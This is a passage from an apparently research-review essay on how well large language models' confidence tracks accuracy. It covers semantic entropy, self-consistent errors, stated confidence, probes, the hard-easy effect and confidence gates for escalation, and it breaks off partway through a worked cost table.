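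A *hallucination* is a false output that a model presents as fact. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) aimed the method only at *confabulations*, the subset of hallucinations that are arbitrary as well as wrong. A model that doesn't know who won an obscure prize may name someone different each time, and semantic entropy will catch that. The famous answer to a riddle isn't arbitrary, so a model may give it every time even when a changed detail makes it wrong, and semantic entropy can miss the error.

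For very short answers, sampling adds little information beyond the token probabilities. If the answer is a single token and the temperature is 1, the samples are random draws from the model's token probabilities, so their agreement only estimates the probability of the most likely token. A lower temperature raises the agreement. At 0.5, a common setting, the model in effect squares each probability and rescales the results, so probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become about 0.99 and 0.01. Sampling can reveal more when the model reasons before it answers, because separate attempts may take different routes.

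### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how well different sources of confidence detect errors that a model repeats across samples. They recorded the answer a model gives when it always picks the most likely token, then sampled 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. If the first answer was wrong and all 15 samples meant the same thing, they called the answer a *self-consistent error*.

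They tested four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. For each model, they compared a set in which the wrong answers varied between samples with a set in which they stayed the same. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the models and question sets.

| Source of confidence | Errors that vary | Errors that never vary |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
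| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy's performance collapsed largely because of how the researchers chose the errors. Every self-consistent error had 15 matching samples, while the samples for right answers could vary, so the errors often looked more certain than the right answers, which can push AUROC below 0.5. The other rows are more informative because the researchers did not use those scores to select the errors. Token probability did little better than chance, while the probes got worse but still worked.

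Self-consistent errors may also make up a larger share of mistakes as models get larger. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. These models date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

### Wrong answers to questions a model can answer

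A model may repeat a wrong answer because it never learned the right one. Errors on altered problems often have a different cause, since the model may be able to solve these problems if it doesn't follow the familiar pattern. These errors are more like confident errors on questions the model can answer correctly.

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such errors in two sets of short factual questions. To check whether a model knew an answer, they put three worked examples before the question and collected six answers, one using the most likely token at each step and five sampled at a temperature of 0.5. They counted the answer as known if the model's answers consistently matched the reference answer exactly.

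They then asked the same question after a different opening. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, Alice and Bob are taking a hard test that Bob only needs to pass. If the model now answered wrongly, it had hallucinated even though it could produce the right answer. Because the right answer stays the same, these are tests of invariance rather than altered problems.

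The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, that token's lead over the second likeliest, and semantic entropy. For each measure they needed a threshold that separates "certain" from "uncertain". They chose the one that makes the fewest mistakes, counting both certain wrong answers and uncertain right ones:

$$T^* = \arg\min_t \bigl(\text{wrong answers above } t + \text{right answers below } t\bigr).$$

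For example, with 100 hallucinations and 100 correct answers, a certainty threshold of 0.5 might leave 20 hallucinations above it and 30 correct answers below it, for 50 mistakes. A threshold of 0.7 might leave 12 hallucinations above it and 45 correct answers below it, for 57 mistakes. The 0.5 threshold is better because it makes fewer mistakes, but it counts 20% of the hallucinations as certain.

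Simhi and colleagues set the confidence threshold using equal numbers of right and wrong answers to make it stricter, but between 10% and 40% of hallucinations still exceeded it. Right answers are much more common in practice, so with the natural mix the best threshold would be lower, to avoid rejecting too many right answers, and more hallucinations would pass.

Further training seemed to make the problem worse. About 20% of hallucinations by the version of Mistral 7B trained to follow instructions had a first-token probability of 0.9 or more, compared with 0.5 or more for about 20% of the base version's hallucinations.

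The high-certainty errors tended to occur on the same questions under both openings, so they were not just random noise. For the base Llama model on trivia, 27% of the questions that produced a high-certainty error under either opening did so under both, compared with about 4% for randomly chosen hallucinations. When the researchers used confidence to reject answers, sampling let through more hallucinations than token probability or the third method they compared.

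In the successor study *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested whether ordinary prompts have the same effect. They used 56 prompts meant to resemble normal use, such as a request for a clear and accurate answer. They counted an answer as known only if the model got it right in all six attempts. Fewer than 6% of questions were borderline, meaning a model got between one and five attempts right.

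Even an instruction to be truthful could cause an error. Gemma 2 9B could identify a solid with five flat faces as a pentahedron, but it answered "pentagon" when the prompt asked for information that is "fully correct and factual".

Between 9% and 43% of hallucinations on known questions were made with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. But hallucinations on known questions were uncommon. With the realistic prompts, the base Mistral model hallucinated on about 5% of known questions in one set and 9% in the other. By token probability, 18% and 40% of these hallucinations were high-certainty, so high-certainty hallucinations occurred on roughly 1% and 4% of known questions.

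Six right answers might not prove that a model knows something, so the researchers also used *steering*, which changes a model's activations while it runs. They pushed the activations away from their average for wrong answers and towards their average for right ones. This adds no facts, so it should help mainly when the model already has the right answer stored. Steering corrected 13% to 21% of hallucinations on known questions, compared with 5% to 7% of those on questions the model had got wrong all six times. The difference supports the distinction between the two groups. But most errors on known questions remained, so steering can't confirm that a model knows a particular answer.

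### Asking the model how sure it is

A model's stated confidence could in principle reveal doubt that never appears in its answers. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested what stated confidence measures. A model answered a question and rated its confidence. In a later step, it saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know".

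Across four non-reasoning models and two question sets, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers poorly, with AUROCs from 0.51 to 0.68. Token probability did better, at 0.62 to 0.80. Stated confidence predicted whether the model would stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, with AUROCs 0.05 to 0.26 higher when the model rated its confidence on a ten-step scale. For token probability, this advantage was small or absent in most cases.

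A model's stated confidence seems to reflect, in part, a tendency to stand by an answer that has little to do with whether the answer is right. Stated confidence predicts very well whether a model will stand by its answer, but it would do so even if it were purely an estimate of correctness, provided the model stood by its answer whenever that estimate was high enough. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model stood by its answer but was close to chance at predicting correctness. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time will probably stand by it too.

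The result may also depend on when someone asks the model for its confidence. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate their confidence before and after they answered a question. The first rating resembles the feeling of knowing that Reder and Ritter studied in people, because the model can judge only from the question.

| Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
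|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

Confidence stated after solving was usually better than confidence stated before, most clearly for Claude on mathematics, where its earlier confidence ranked answers no better than chance. The exception for Claude was logic puzzles, where its calibration and discrimination both got worse. Kale suggests that writing out long reasoning can sometimes create false certainty. Both models were also poorly calibrated on 201 questions in Marathi about local events, which training text rarely covers. On these questions, ECE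 fell from 0.42 before solving to 0.29 after for GPT-5.4, and from 0.38 to 0.26 for Claude.

Two annotators also sorted 200 wrong answers by type. The models' confidence was highest for answers with fabricated facts or misused theorems, averaging 0.84 before solving and still 0.76 after. This may be partly because the category's definition required the model to have stated the false material "confidently". Confidence was lowest for errors of reasoning. Errors on altered problems could be of either type, so it is hard to say which result applies to them.

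Another problem with asking afterwards is that models favour answers that appear to be their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed models the same answer either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They did this for all four options of each multiple-choice question, including those the model would not have chosen.

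Across six open models, average confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own than when it appeared as the user's. The difference was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". In GPT-5.2, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points. Models' tendency to agree too readily with users would have had the opposite effect.

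The bias also appeared on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where it averaged 8 to 11 points. Of the tests, TruthfulQA is the most similar to altered problems, because its wrong answers are often familiar.

A simple way to counter this bias is to present the model's answer as the user's when asking for its confidence, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found improved calibration. It is less clear how well the resulting confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, because the study reports ECE and Brier scores but not AUROC. Lowering an overconfident model's confidence in every answer can improve calibration without improving that separation. There is some evidence that the effect is more selective, since a group of wrong answers got confidence near zero when presented as the user's but up to 60% when presented as the model's own.

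Overconfidence also remained after the change. Only one of the four options can be right, so the confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total fell from 198–315% to 135–243%.

### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Developers can train a model to predict whether it will be right, instead of asking it to state its confidence as a number. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied what models learn from such training, using ten small open models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. They measured a model's accuracy on each question as the probability it gave to the right option.

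The researchers trained each model, together with a linear probe on its activations, to predict this accuracy before answering. They then tested them on topics left out of the training. Before training, the models' stated confidence had an average correlation of only 0.04 with accuracy. After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73. Part of the improvement may come from using a probe instead of a stated percentage, rather than from the training.

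The trained confidence could be following either of two things. One is accuracy. The other is *output consistency*, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are on a single option, right or wrong. With $M$ options, it is

$$1 - \frac{H}{\ln M},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the option probabilities. Suppose that on a question with four options, a model gives 0.9 to a wrong option and 0.1 to the right one. The entropy is 0.33, as in the riddle example, so output consistency is 1 − 0.33/1.39, or about 0.77, while accuracy is 0.1. Confidence that follows accuracy will expose the error, and confidence that follows consistency will hide it.

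Whether trained confidence followed consistency or accuracy more closely depended on the questions. On medical questions, the trained confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It was much too high on many questions that the model reliably got wrong, and it never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing. On arithmetic, the same model's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency.

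Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how similar the test questions were to those used to train confidence. The arithmetic test used easy multiplication, while the training had included easy addition and harder multiplication. The medical test covered whole topics missing from the training, such as ophthalmology. When they tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the models' confidence followed consistency instead.

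The same pattern held for individual questions. The researchers used numerical summaries of the text to measure each test question's distance from the 100 most similar training questions. As this distance increased, confidence matched consistency more closely than it matched accuracy (correlation 0.49).

In this study, "near the training data" means near the questions used to train confidence, not near the text from which the model first learned language. A famous riddle is familiar from that text but may be nothing like those questions. The study therefore does not show whether confidence is more or less accurate on familiar problems.

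The models' confidence also began to track consistency early in training, before it tracked accuracy on particular kinds of question. The researchers suggest that consistency is useful on any topic because it comes from the model's own preferences, whereas the model has to learn its accuracy from how it did on similar questions.

To test whether consistency is easy to detect simply because the network's last layers are about to turn it into answer probabilities, the researchers retrained everything with the probe halfway through the network. Confidence still followed consistency on science and medicine, so information about consistency is available well before the final layers. On arithmetic, the advantage of accuracy almost disappeared.

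Adding similar questions to the confidence training might not be enough to catch errors on altered problems. The Monday riddle is very close to the Friday riddle by a measure of text similarity. If the training included only the Friday version and the model got it right, the model might learn to be confident on both, though nobody has tested this. The study also covered only small models that answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, so larger models that reason may learn something different.

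### When a probe catches the error

The researchers suspect that some consistent errors cannot be detected from inside a model, because a false belief as strong as a true one may produce the same internal signal. But in tests by Tan and colleagues, another probe, trained on the kind of questions it was tested on, separated self-consistent errors from right answers with an AUROC of at least 0.75, even though sampling could not.

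Adding a probe on a second model that processed the same answer raised this to between 0.81 and 0.93. A second model can help because it often doesn't share the error. On questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, the much larger Llama 3.1 70B made the same errors only 9.6% of the time. This advantage may be smaller on altered versions of famous problems, where different models have probably learned the same original answer. On the altered ants puzzle, for instance, the GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4.

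*HACK* also compared detection methods by *CM-Score*, the share of high-certainty hallucinations a method catches on questions the model can answer correctly. Methods based on sampling and entropy did much worse on these errors than on hallucinations overall, where they did well, while a linear probe did almost as well on both. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the sampling and entropy methods, because the researchers selected these errors for their high certainty. Raising the share of high-certainty errors in the training examples to 65% improved the probe further. Probes trained on one style of prompt worked almost as well on others.

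*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports similar findings, although it uses the terms differently from Farquhar and colleagues. It classifies errors that vary between samples as "semantic illusion" rather than "confabulation". Methods that use a model's internal states detected the most confabulations, as the paper defines them, and methods that use the model's written statements about its uncertainty detected the fewest.

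The probes' training may explain why these results differ from those of Yax and colleagues. The more successful probes used activations from after the model had answered, and their training included many of the errors they were meant to catch. In *HACK*, the model had also learned the right answer, and the conflict between that knowledge and its reply might leave a detectable trace. Altered problems could leave a similar trace when a model detects the changed detail and then ignores it, as Qwen3-32B often did.

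In the surname experiment, a strong association also weakened detectors based on internal activations, so probes may be unreliable on altered problems. A probe trained only on ordinary questions has had little chance to learn the difference between an original problem and its altered version. To find out whether probes work on altered problems, researchers would have to train them on both versions of some riddles and test them on riddles left out of training.

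## Whether familiar-looking inputs are where confidence is worst

Nobody has directly tested whether models' overconfidence gap is larger on altered problems than on any other kind of input. Models also show gaps of 34 to 55 points on coding tasks and unsolved mathematics, where there is no famous answer to repeat. The gap tends to grow as questions get harder for the model, but difficulty doesn't explain all of the variation, so the gap could still be larger on altered problems than on unfamiliar ones that are equally hard.

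### Three meanings of "worst"

The group of questions where confidence is "worst" could be the one where it most exceeds accuracy, where it is poorest at ranking right answers above wrong ones, or where the largest share of answers are confident errors. The worst group can differ depending on the measure. The table shows ten hypothetical answers from each of three groups, with a confidence threshold of 0.8 for confident errors.

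| Group | Right answers | Wrong answers | Overconfidence gap | AUROC | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered riddles | 6 at 0.95 | 4 at 0.85 | +0.31 | 1.0 | 4 |
| Unsolved mathematics | 1 at 0.7 | 9 at 0.6 | +0.51 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Obscure facts | 5 at 0.5 | 5 at 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The mathematics questions have the largest gap, the obscure-fact questions have the poorest discrimination, and the riddles have the most confident errors. The last result depends on the threshold for counting an error as confident. At 0.9 the riddles would have no confident errors, and at 0.55 the mathematics questions would have nine.

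### The selection objection

Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.9 in every answer. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.4 on any set of questions that it gets right half the time, whether they are altered riddles or obscure tax questions. Researchers who choose questions because models fail them, as Wu and colleagues did with their impossible requests, will therefore tend to find overconfidence whether or not the questions look familiar.

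Psychologists have had a similar dispute about people. *Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) proposed a theory of why people seem overconfident about general knowledge, and part of the debate was about how researchers sample their questions. Suppose someone guesses that the larger of two cities is the one with the better-known football team, and this works 80% of the time. Being 80% confident is right for randomly chosen pairs of cities, but a quiz made up of exceptions would make the same person look badly overconfident. An altered riddle is such an exception, because the famous answer is nearly always right when the familiar wording appears.

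Selecting questions by their results has an even stronger effect on calibration error. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) analyzes questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero by construction, so the calibration error equals the average confidence. It rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude between low and high effort. Longer reasoning made the models surer of answers that stayed wrong, but the size of the error doesn't show whether calibration is worse on these questions than on others.

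The objection assumes that confidence hardly changes from question to question, which is nearly true for some models. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three short handwritten answers about happiness and asked them to match each to a writer aged 17, 28 or 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer. The familiar association of formal writing with older writers led to the wrong choice, as familiar associations do in altered problems.

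Average stated confidence ranged from 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 88% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but each model's ratings had a standard deviation of only 5 to 13 points. Confidence therefore varied more between models than between right and wrong answers. Only Claude Fable 5 was more confident when it was right, and the correlation between its confidence and correctness was just 0.12. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. When the models were given the texts without context, the overconfidence gap ranged from −0.27 for Claude Fable 5 to +0.65 for DeepSeek V4.

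Three texts are too few to show how confidence varies across questions in general. Lee also chose them because they ran against the stereotype, so the selection objection applies to this study too. But other studies have also found a weak link between confidence and accuracy. Yax and colleagues found almost no correlation in small models before training. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 72,000 confidence ratings from a memory test with a delay. Accuracy did not predict confidence in that test once the analysis accounted for the model and test conditions, though it did in a simpler version without the delay.

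The weak claim survives this objection, because a model that gives 0.9 to everything is still overconfident on altered problems.

### How much difficulty explains

If confidence changes less than accuracy as questions get harder, a model will be overconfident on hard questions and may be underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the *hard-easy effect*. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) looked for it in a preregistered analysis of 11 models and six sets of questions. The models stated an average confidence of 88% and got 79% of the questions right. The gap varied, as GPT-4o's results illustrate.

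| Question set | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science trivia | 97% | 92% | −5 |
| Reading passages from the SAT, a US school exam | 93% | 79% | −14 |
| True-or-false trivia | 85% | 93% | +8 |
| Predicting a person's lifespan | 55% | 60% | +5 |
| Judging supplied answers | 52% | 76% | +24 |
| Logic puzzles from the LSAT, a US law school exam | 36% | 86% | +50 |

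Where answers were supplied, the models only rated their confidence in them, so accuracy is the share of those answers that were right. GPT-4o's largest gap between confidence and accuracy was on the logic puzzles, the hardest set for it. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 97% of the same puzzles right with an average confidence of 98%, so the puzzles don't always produce a large gap.

The lifespan questions give the cleanest test, because they change the difficulty and almost nothing else. A model learns an American's sex and the age that person has already reached, guesses the age at death, and states how likely the guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Michael and colleagues calculated the true probability from US government life tables. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability 9.6%. For the 20-year range, the figures were 80.5% and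 92.0%. A straight line through these two points is

$$\text{confidence} \approx 0.29 + 0.56 \times \text{accuracy},$$

and subtracting accuracy from both sides gives

$$\text{gap} \approx 0.29 - 0.44 \times \text{accuracy}.$$

The gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks as accuracy rises, and turns negative when accuracy reaches about 66%. Michael and colleagues explain this pattern as a statistical result of confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy, which can happen without the model having memorised a wrong answer. Some models had probably seen the life tables in training, but the effect remained in the half of the answers that showed no sign of prior exposure.

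The effect varied widely between models. Michael and colleagues measured how fast each model's gap grew as the lifespan questions got harder. A value near 1 means confidence doesn't respond to difficulty, and 0 means it keeps pace. The average was 0.73 for ordinary chat models and 0.17 for reasoning models. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, which makes it close to the hypothetical model in the selection objection that has the same confidence in everything.

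Calibration also gets worse on hard questions for other sources of confidence. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on school, college and expert questions. Llama 3 70B's token probabilities had an ECE of 0.05 on school biology and 0.29 on expert chemistry. For GPT-4o's stated confidence, the ECE on the same two sets was 0.03 and 0.49. The paper also compared the models with earlier results from people, who adjusted their confidence more as questions got harder.

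Even so, accuracy alone doesn't determine the gap. About half of the supplied answers were right, close to GPT-4o's accuracy on the lifespan questions, but its gap was 24 points on the supplied answers and only 5 on the lifespan questions. One possible reason is that the prompt presented the supplied answers as the model's own, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found raises confidence. Another is that a lifespan is obviously uncertain. If such features can widen the gap by nearly 20 points at similar accuracy, familiarity might too.

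### Easy for people, hard for models

Altered riddles are a useful test of the difficulty explanation because most people solve them, but models get only about half of them right. The hard-easy effect depends on how hard a question is for whoever answers it, so these riddles are hard for models. At an accuracy of 0.5, the line from the lifespan questions predicts a confidence of about 0.57, a gap of about 0.07. The exact figures would differ for another kind of question, but if the difficulty explanation is right, the gap should be no larger than on unfamiliar riddles that models get right half the time.

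But a model can't directly check its own accuracy, so it has to estimate a question's difficulty from the question itself. An altered riddle looks easy because it is short, uses everyday words and closely resembles a problem with a known answer. If confidence depends on how hard a question looks, it will stay close to its level for the original riddle, and the gap between confidence and accuracy will be larger than on an unfamiliar question that looks as hard as it is. In that case, difficulty and familiarity are not competing explanations, because familiarity makes the model underestimate the difficulty.

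Some evidence suggests that models misjudge difficulty in this way. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, asked models to rate the difficulty of 60 unpublished graduate economics problems without solving them. In separate attempts, the models solved 67% of the quarter they had rated easiest, 68% of the next quarter, 59% of the third and 38% of the hardest. They could recognise the hardest problems but barely distinguished between the rest.

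How hard a problem is for people is also a limited guide to how hard it is for models. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) found correlations between the two of 0.35 and 0.54 in two sets of competition mathematics problems. They also tested whether different measures of confidence drop on problems that many other models fail. Semantic entropy correlated with this kind of difficulty at 0.51, but the average entropy of the token probabilities did so at only about 0.25. The size of a hard-easy effect may therefore depend on how researchers measure confidence, but semantic entropy may not keep this advantage on altered riddles.

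On factual questions, familiarity seems to affect confidence separately from knowledge. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that models typically rated their confidence at 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones. GPT-4o's ratings correlated more with the subject's fame (0.31) than with whether the model had known the fact (0.21), while Claude's correlated about equally with both. If models lower their confidence when a subject is obscure, the claim that confidence is worst on familiar-looking inputs is more likely to hold when those inputs are compared with obscure facts than with other hard tasks.

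### Large gaps without a famous original

Agents that repair software can be just as overconfident, even though they usually have no well-known answer to repeat. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repairs that often involve several files. A second agent running on the same model then reviewed each repair and estimated the chance that it worked.

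For *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved mathematics problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. They removed 13 that turned out to be already solved or badly stated. The model solved nine of the other 87.

| Task | Model | Average estimate | Success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
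| Software repairs | GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Software repairs | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Software repairs | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |
| Unsolved mathematics | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% | 0.71 |

The mathematics problems show one of the largest gaps in the table but the best discrimination. The model solved four of the 17 problems it gave itself at least a 75% chance of solving, and five of the other 70. The gap is probably wider because the model chose the problems itself, and keeping only those with high estimates also keeps those it overestimated most. It also made these estimates before trying the problems, so they measure its confidence that it could find a proof, not its confidence in a finished proof.

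The overconfidence gap can disappear while discrimination gets worse. Kaddour and colleagues also had agents estimate their chance of success while still working. Claude's average estimate was 31 points too high a quarter of the way through and 10 points too low three quarters of the way through. Over the same period, AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52 as the agents grew more doubtful about both successful and failing work.

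If "familiar" means anything that looks plausible, the strong claim covers nearly every confident error, and hardly any evidence could count against it. Under that definition, familiarity could be at work here too, because a faulty repair often looks like good code. Kaddour and colleagues suggest something similar. Agents that saw only the task ranked successes and failures slightly better than agents that also saw the finished repair, although the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

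Research on answering questions from documents has found smaller gaps between confidence and accuracy, but many confident errors. In the September 2026 audit *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez had six leading models answer 41 questions three times each, using finance documents written for the test. When many irrelevant documents were included, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in 118 of its 123 answers. Its confidence in those 118 averaged 98%, and 81% of them were right, a gap of 17 points. For answers in which Claude Fable 5 stated at least 90% confidence, the gap was under 5 points.

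The six models gave 167 wrong answers with a stated confidence, and 120 of them (72%) had a confidence of at least 80%. These confident errors made up about 16% of all answers. The automatic marker had rejected some correct answers because of their wording, and a provisional re-marking lowered the 72% to about 50%.

The gap on the car wash question is larger than any of these, but it comes from a single question and a two-word score. On the everyday choices without a hidden requirement, Claude Opus 4.6 had a gap of about 0.18, smaller than any of the three models' gaps on finished software repairs. These comparisons mix models and sources of confidence, so they can't refute the strong claim for a particular model. They show that large gaps are common even on inputs that aren't variations on a famous original.

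### The experiment that would decide it

A decisive experiment would compare original problems, their altered versions and unfamiliar problems that the same model gets right equally often. The originals would show whether confidence falls at all when the detail changes. The unfamiliar problems would show whether altered problems have a larger gap than their difficulty explains. With accuracy equal, the difference between the two gaps is simply the difference in average confidence:

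$$\text{gap}_{\text{altered}} - \text{gap}_{\text{unfamiliar}} = \text{conf}_{\text{altered}} - \text{conf}_{\text{unfamiliar}}.$$

Suppose a model correctly answers half of the altered problems and half of the unfamiliar ones. If its average confidence is 0.7 on both groups, it exceeds accuracy by 0.2 on both, and difficulty explains the gap. If its average confidence is 0.9 on the altered problems and 0.6 on the unfamiliar ones, the gaps are 0.4 and 0.1, so the gap is 0.3 larger on the altered problems. With 100 problems in each group and a standard deviation in confidence of 0.2, the standard error of this difference would be about 0.03, small enough to detect an extra gap of 0.1.

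Researchers should match problems on one set of answers and measure accuracy and confidence on another. A problem that a model solves 70% of the time will yield five or fewer right answers in ten about 15% of the time. If researchers used those ten answers both to classify it as a 50% problem and to calculate the gap between confidence and accuracy, the selection alone would make the model look overconfident. They would also have to match problems separately for each model, since a puzzle that is hard for GPT-4o can be easy for Gemini.

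The unfamiliar group should include several kinds of question, such as obscure facts, new logic puzzles and hard mathematics, because the strong claim is that confidence is worse on altered problems than on any of these. Some of the unfamiliar problems should also contain a trap. Otherwise, a larger gap on altered problems could come from misleading wording rather than the fame of the original problems.

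To check which problems are familiar, researchers could use the three methods in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026): searching for the questions online, rewording them to see whether accuracy falls, and testing whether the model can reconstruct missing text. They should then measure confidence by token probability, stated confidence, sample consistency and a probe, and report the gap, AUROC and confident errors separately for each measure, because the strong claim might hold for sample consistency, say, but fail for a probe.

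Existing studies have parts of this design. Li and colleagues use closely matched pairs of everyday choices and collect repeated answers, but they include no unfamiliar problems of equal difficulty. Confidence has been measured on the medical questions in mARC-QA, but those questions have no originals to compare them with. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) describes a way to hold accuracy constant. A small model answers a problem once, and the researchers reuse that answer while they rename people, reorder facts or add irrelevant context, so only the confidence can change. However, these changes never alter the correct answer, so they don't produce the kind of altered problem this design needs.

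Akimitsu's study added an irrelevant passage to economics problems that have no famous original. Thirty-eight models answered each problem five times with and without the passage. The passage lowered accuracy by about 12 points, but on average the models' answers stayed about as consistent as before. Models without a reasoning mode became slightly more consistent, while those that reason by default became slightly less so. The models also rated the problems with the passage as slightly easier, although this could be chance. Despite the paper's title, Akimitsu did not ask the models how confident they were in their answers. The consistency results still suggest that an unfamiliar problem can mislead a model without making its answers less consistent.

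The quickest way to run the full experiment may be to extend the riddle study by Fascendini and colleagues, which already includes original riddles, altered versions, recitation scores and repeated answers. It mainly lacks new riddles that the same models answer correctly about half the time.

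## What a confidence gate does with these errors

A confidence gate stops a wrong answer only if the model's confidence in it is low. If confidence stays high on altered problems, the gate lets the familiar wrong answer through, and a stricter threshold may only send reviewers more ordinary cases that didn't need review. Altered problems can then cause most of the errors that get past the gate, even if they make up a small share of all cases.

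Experiments on gates and escalation have used loan applications, trivia, routine medical requests and simulated household tasks, but not altered versions of famous problems, so most of them provide only indirect evidence about such problems.

### When to act and when to ask

The right threshold depends on two costs. Let $c_w$ be the cost of acting on a wrong answer and $c_l$ the cost of a person's time. Suppose that acting on a right answer costs nothing and that the person always gets the case right. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, acting on it costs $(1-p)\,c_w$ on average, while escalating it costs $c_l$. Acting is cheaper when

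$$(1-p)\,c_w < c_l, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > 1 - \frac{c_l}{c_w}.$$

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that only this threshold minimises the expected cost when confidence is perfectly calibrated.

If a wrong action costs 100 and a review costs 5, the threshold is 1 − 5/100 = 0.95, so an answer with 0.97 confidence passes. If that confidence is accurate, acting costs 3 on average, which is 2 less than a review. But if the model is right only half the time on such cases, acting costs 50 on average, ten times as much as a review.

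DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also consider a model whose confidence is too high by the same amount, $\mu$, on every case. Its gate behaves like one with accurate confidence and a threshold of $1 - c_l/c_w - \mu$. In the example, $\mu$ is 0.47, so the gate passes answers with only a 48% chance of being right. Kaddour and colleagues found gaps of this size in coding agents, whose estimates were 34 to 55 points too high.

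An operator who knew of a small, fixed bias in the model's confidence could correct it by raising the threshold by the same amount. This doesn't work if the model is very overconfident on altered problems but well calibrated on ordinary ones. A correction large enough for the altered problems would send nearly every ordinary problem to review.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that a medical agent escalate when its estimated chance of success falls below 0.9, and that an agent summarising content escalate below 0.5. By the cost rule, these thresholds suit cases where an error is ten times as bad as an escalation for the medical agent and twice as bad for the summarising agent. In the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), an agent with low confidence and conflicting evidence declares that it is abstaining, and the system passes the case to a person. A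 model that is confident in a familiar but wrong answer would trigger neither procedure.

### A tenth of the cases, most of the errors

Suppose a gate receives 900 ordinary cases and 100 altered ones, and the costs are again 100 and 5. All numbers in this example are invented.

| | Ordinary | Altered | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Passed by the gate | 800 | 90 | 890 |
| Errors among passed cases | 16 | 45 | 61 |
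| Error rate among passed cases | 2.0% | 50.0% | 6.9% |
| Cost with the gate | 2,100 | 4,550 | 6,650 |
| Cost of escalating every case | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |

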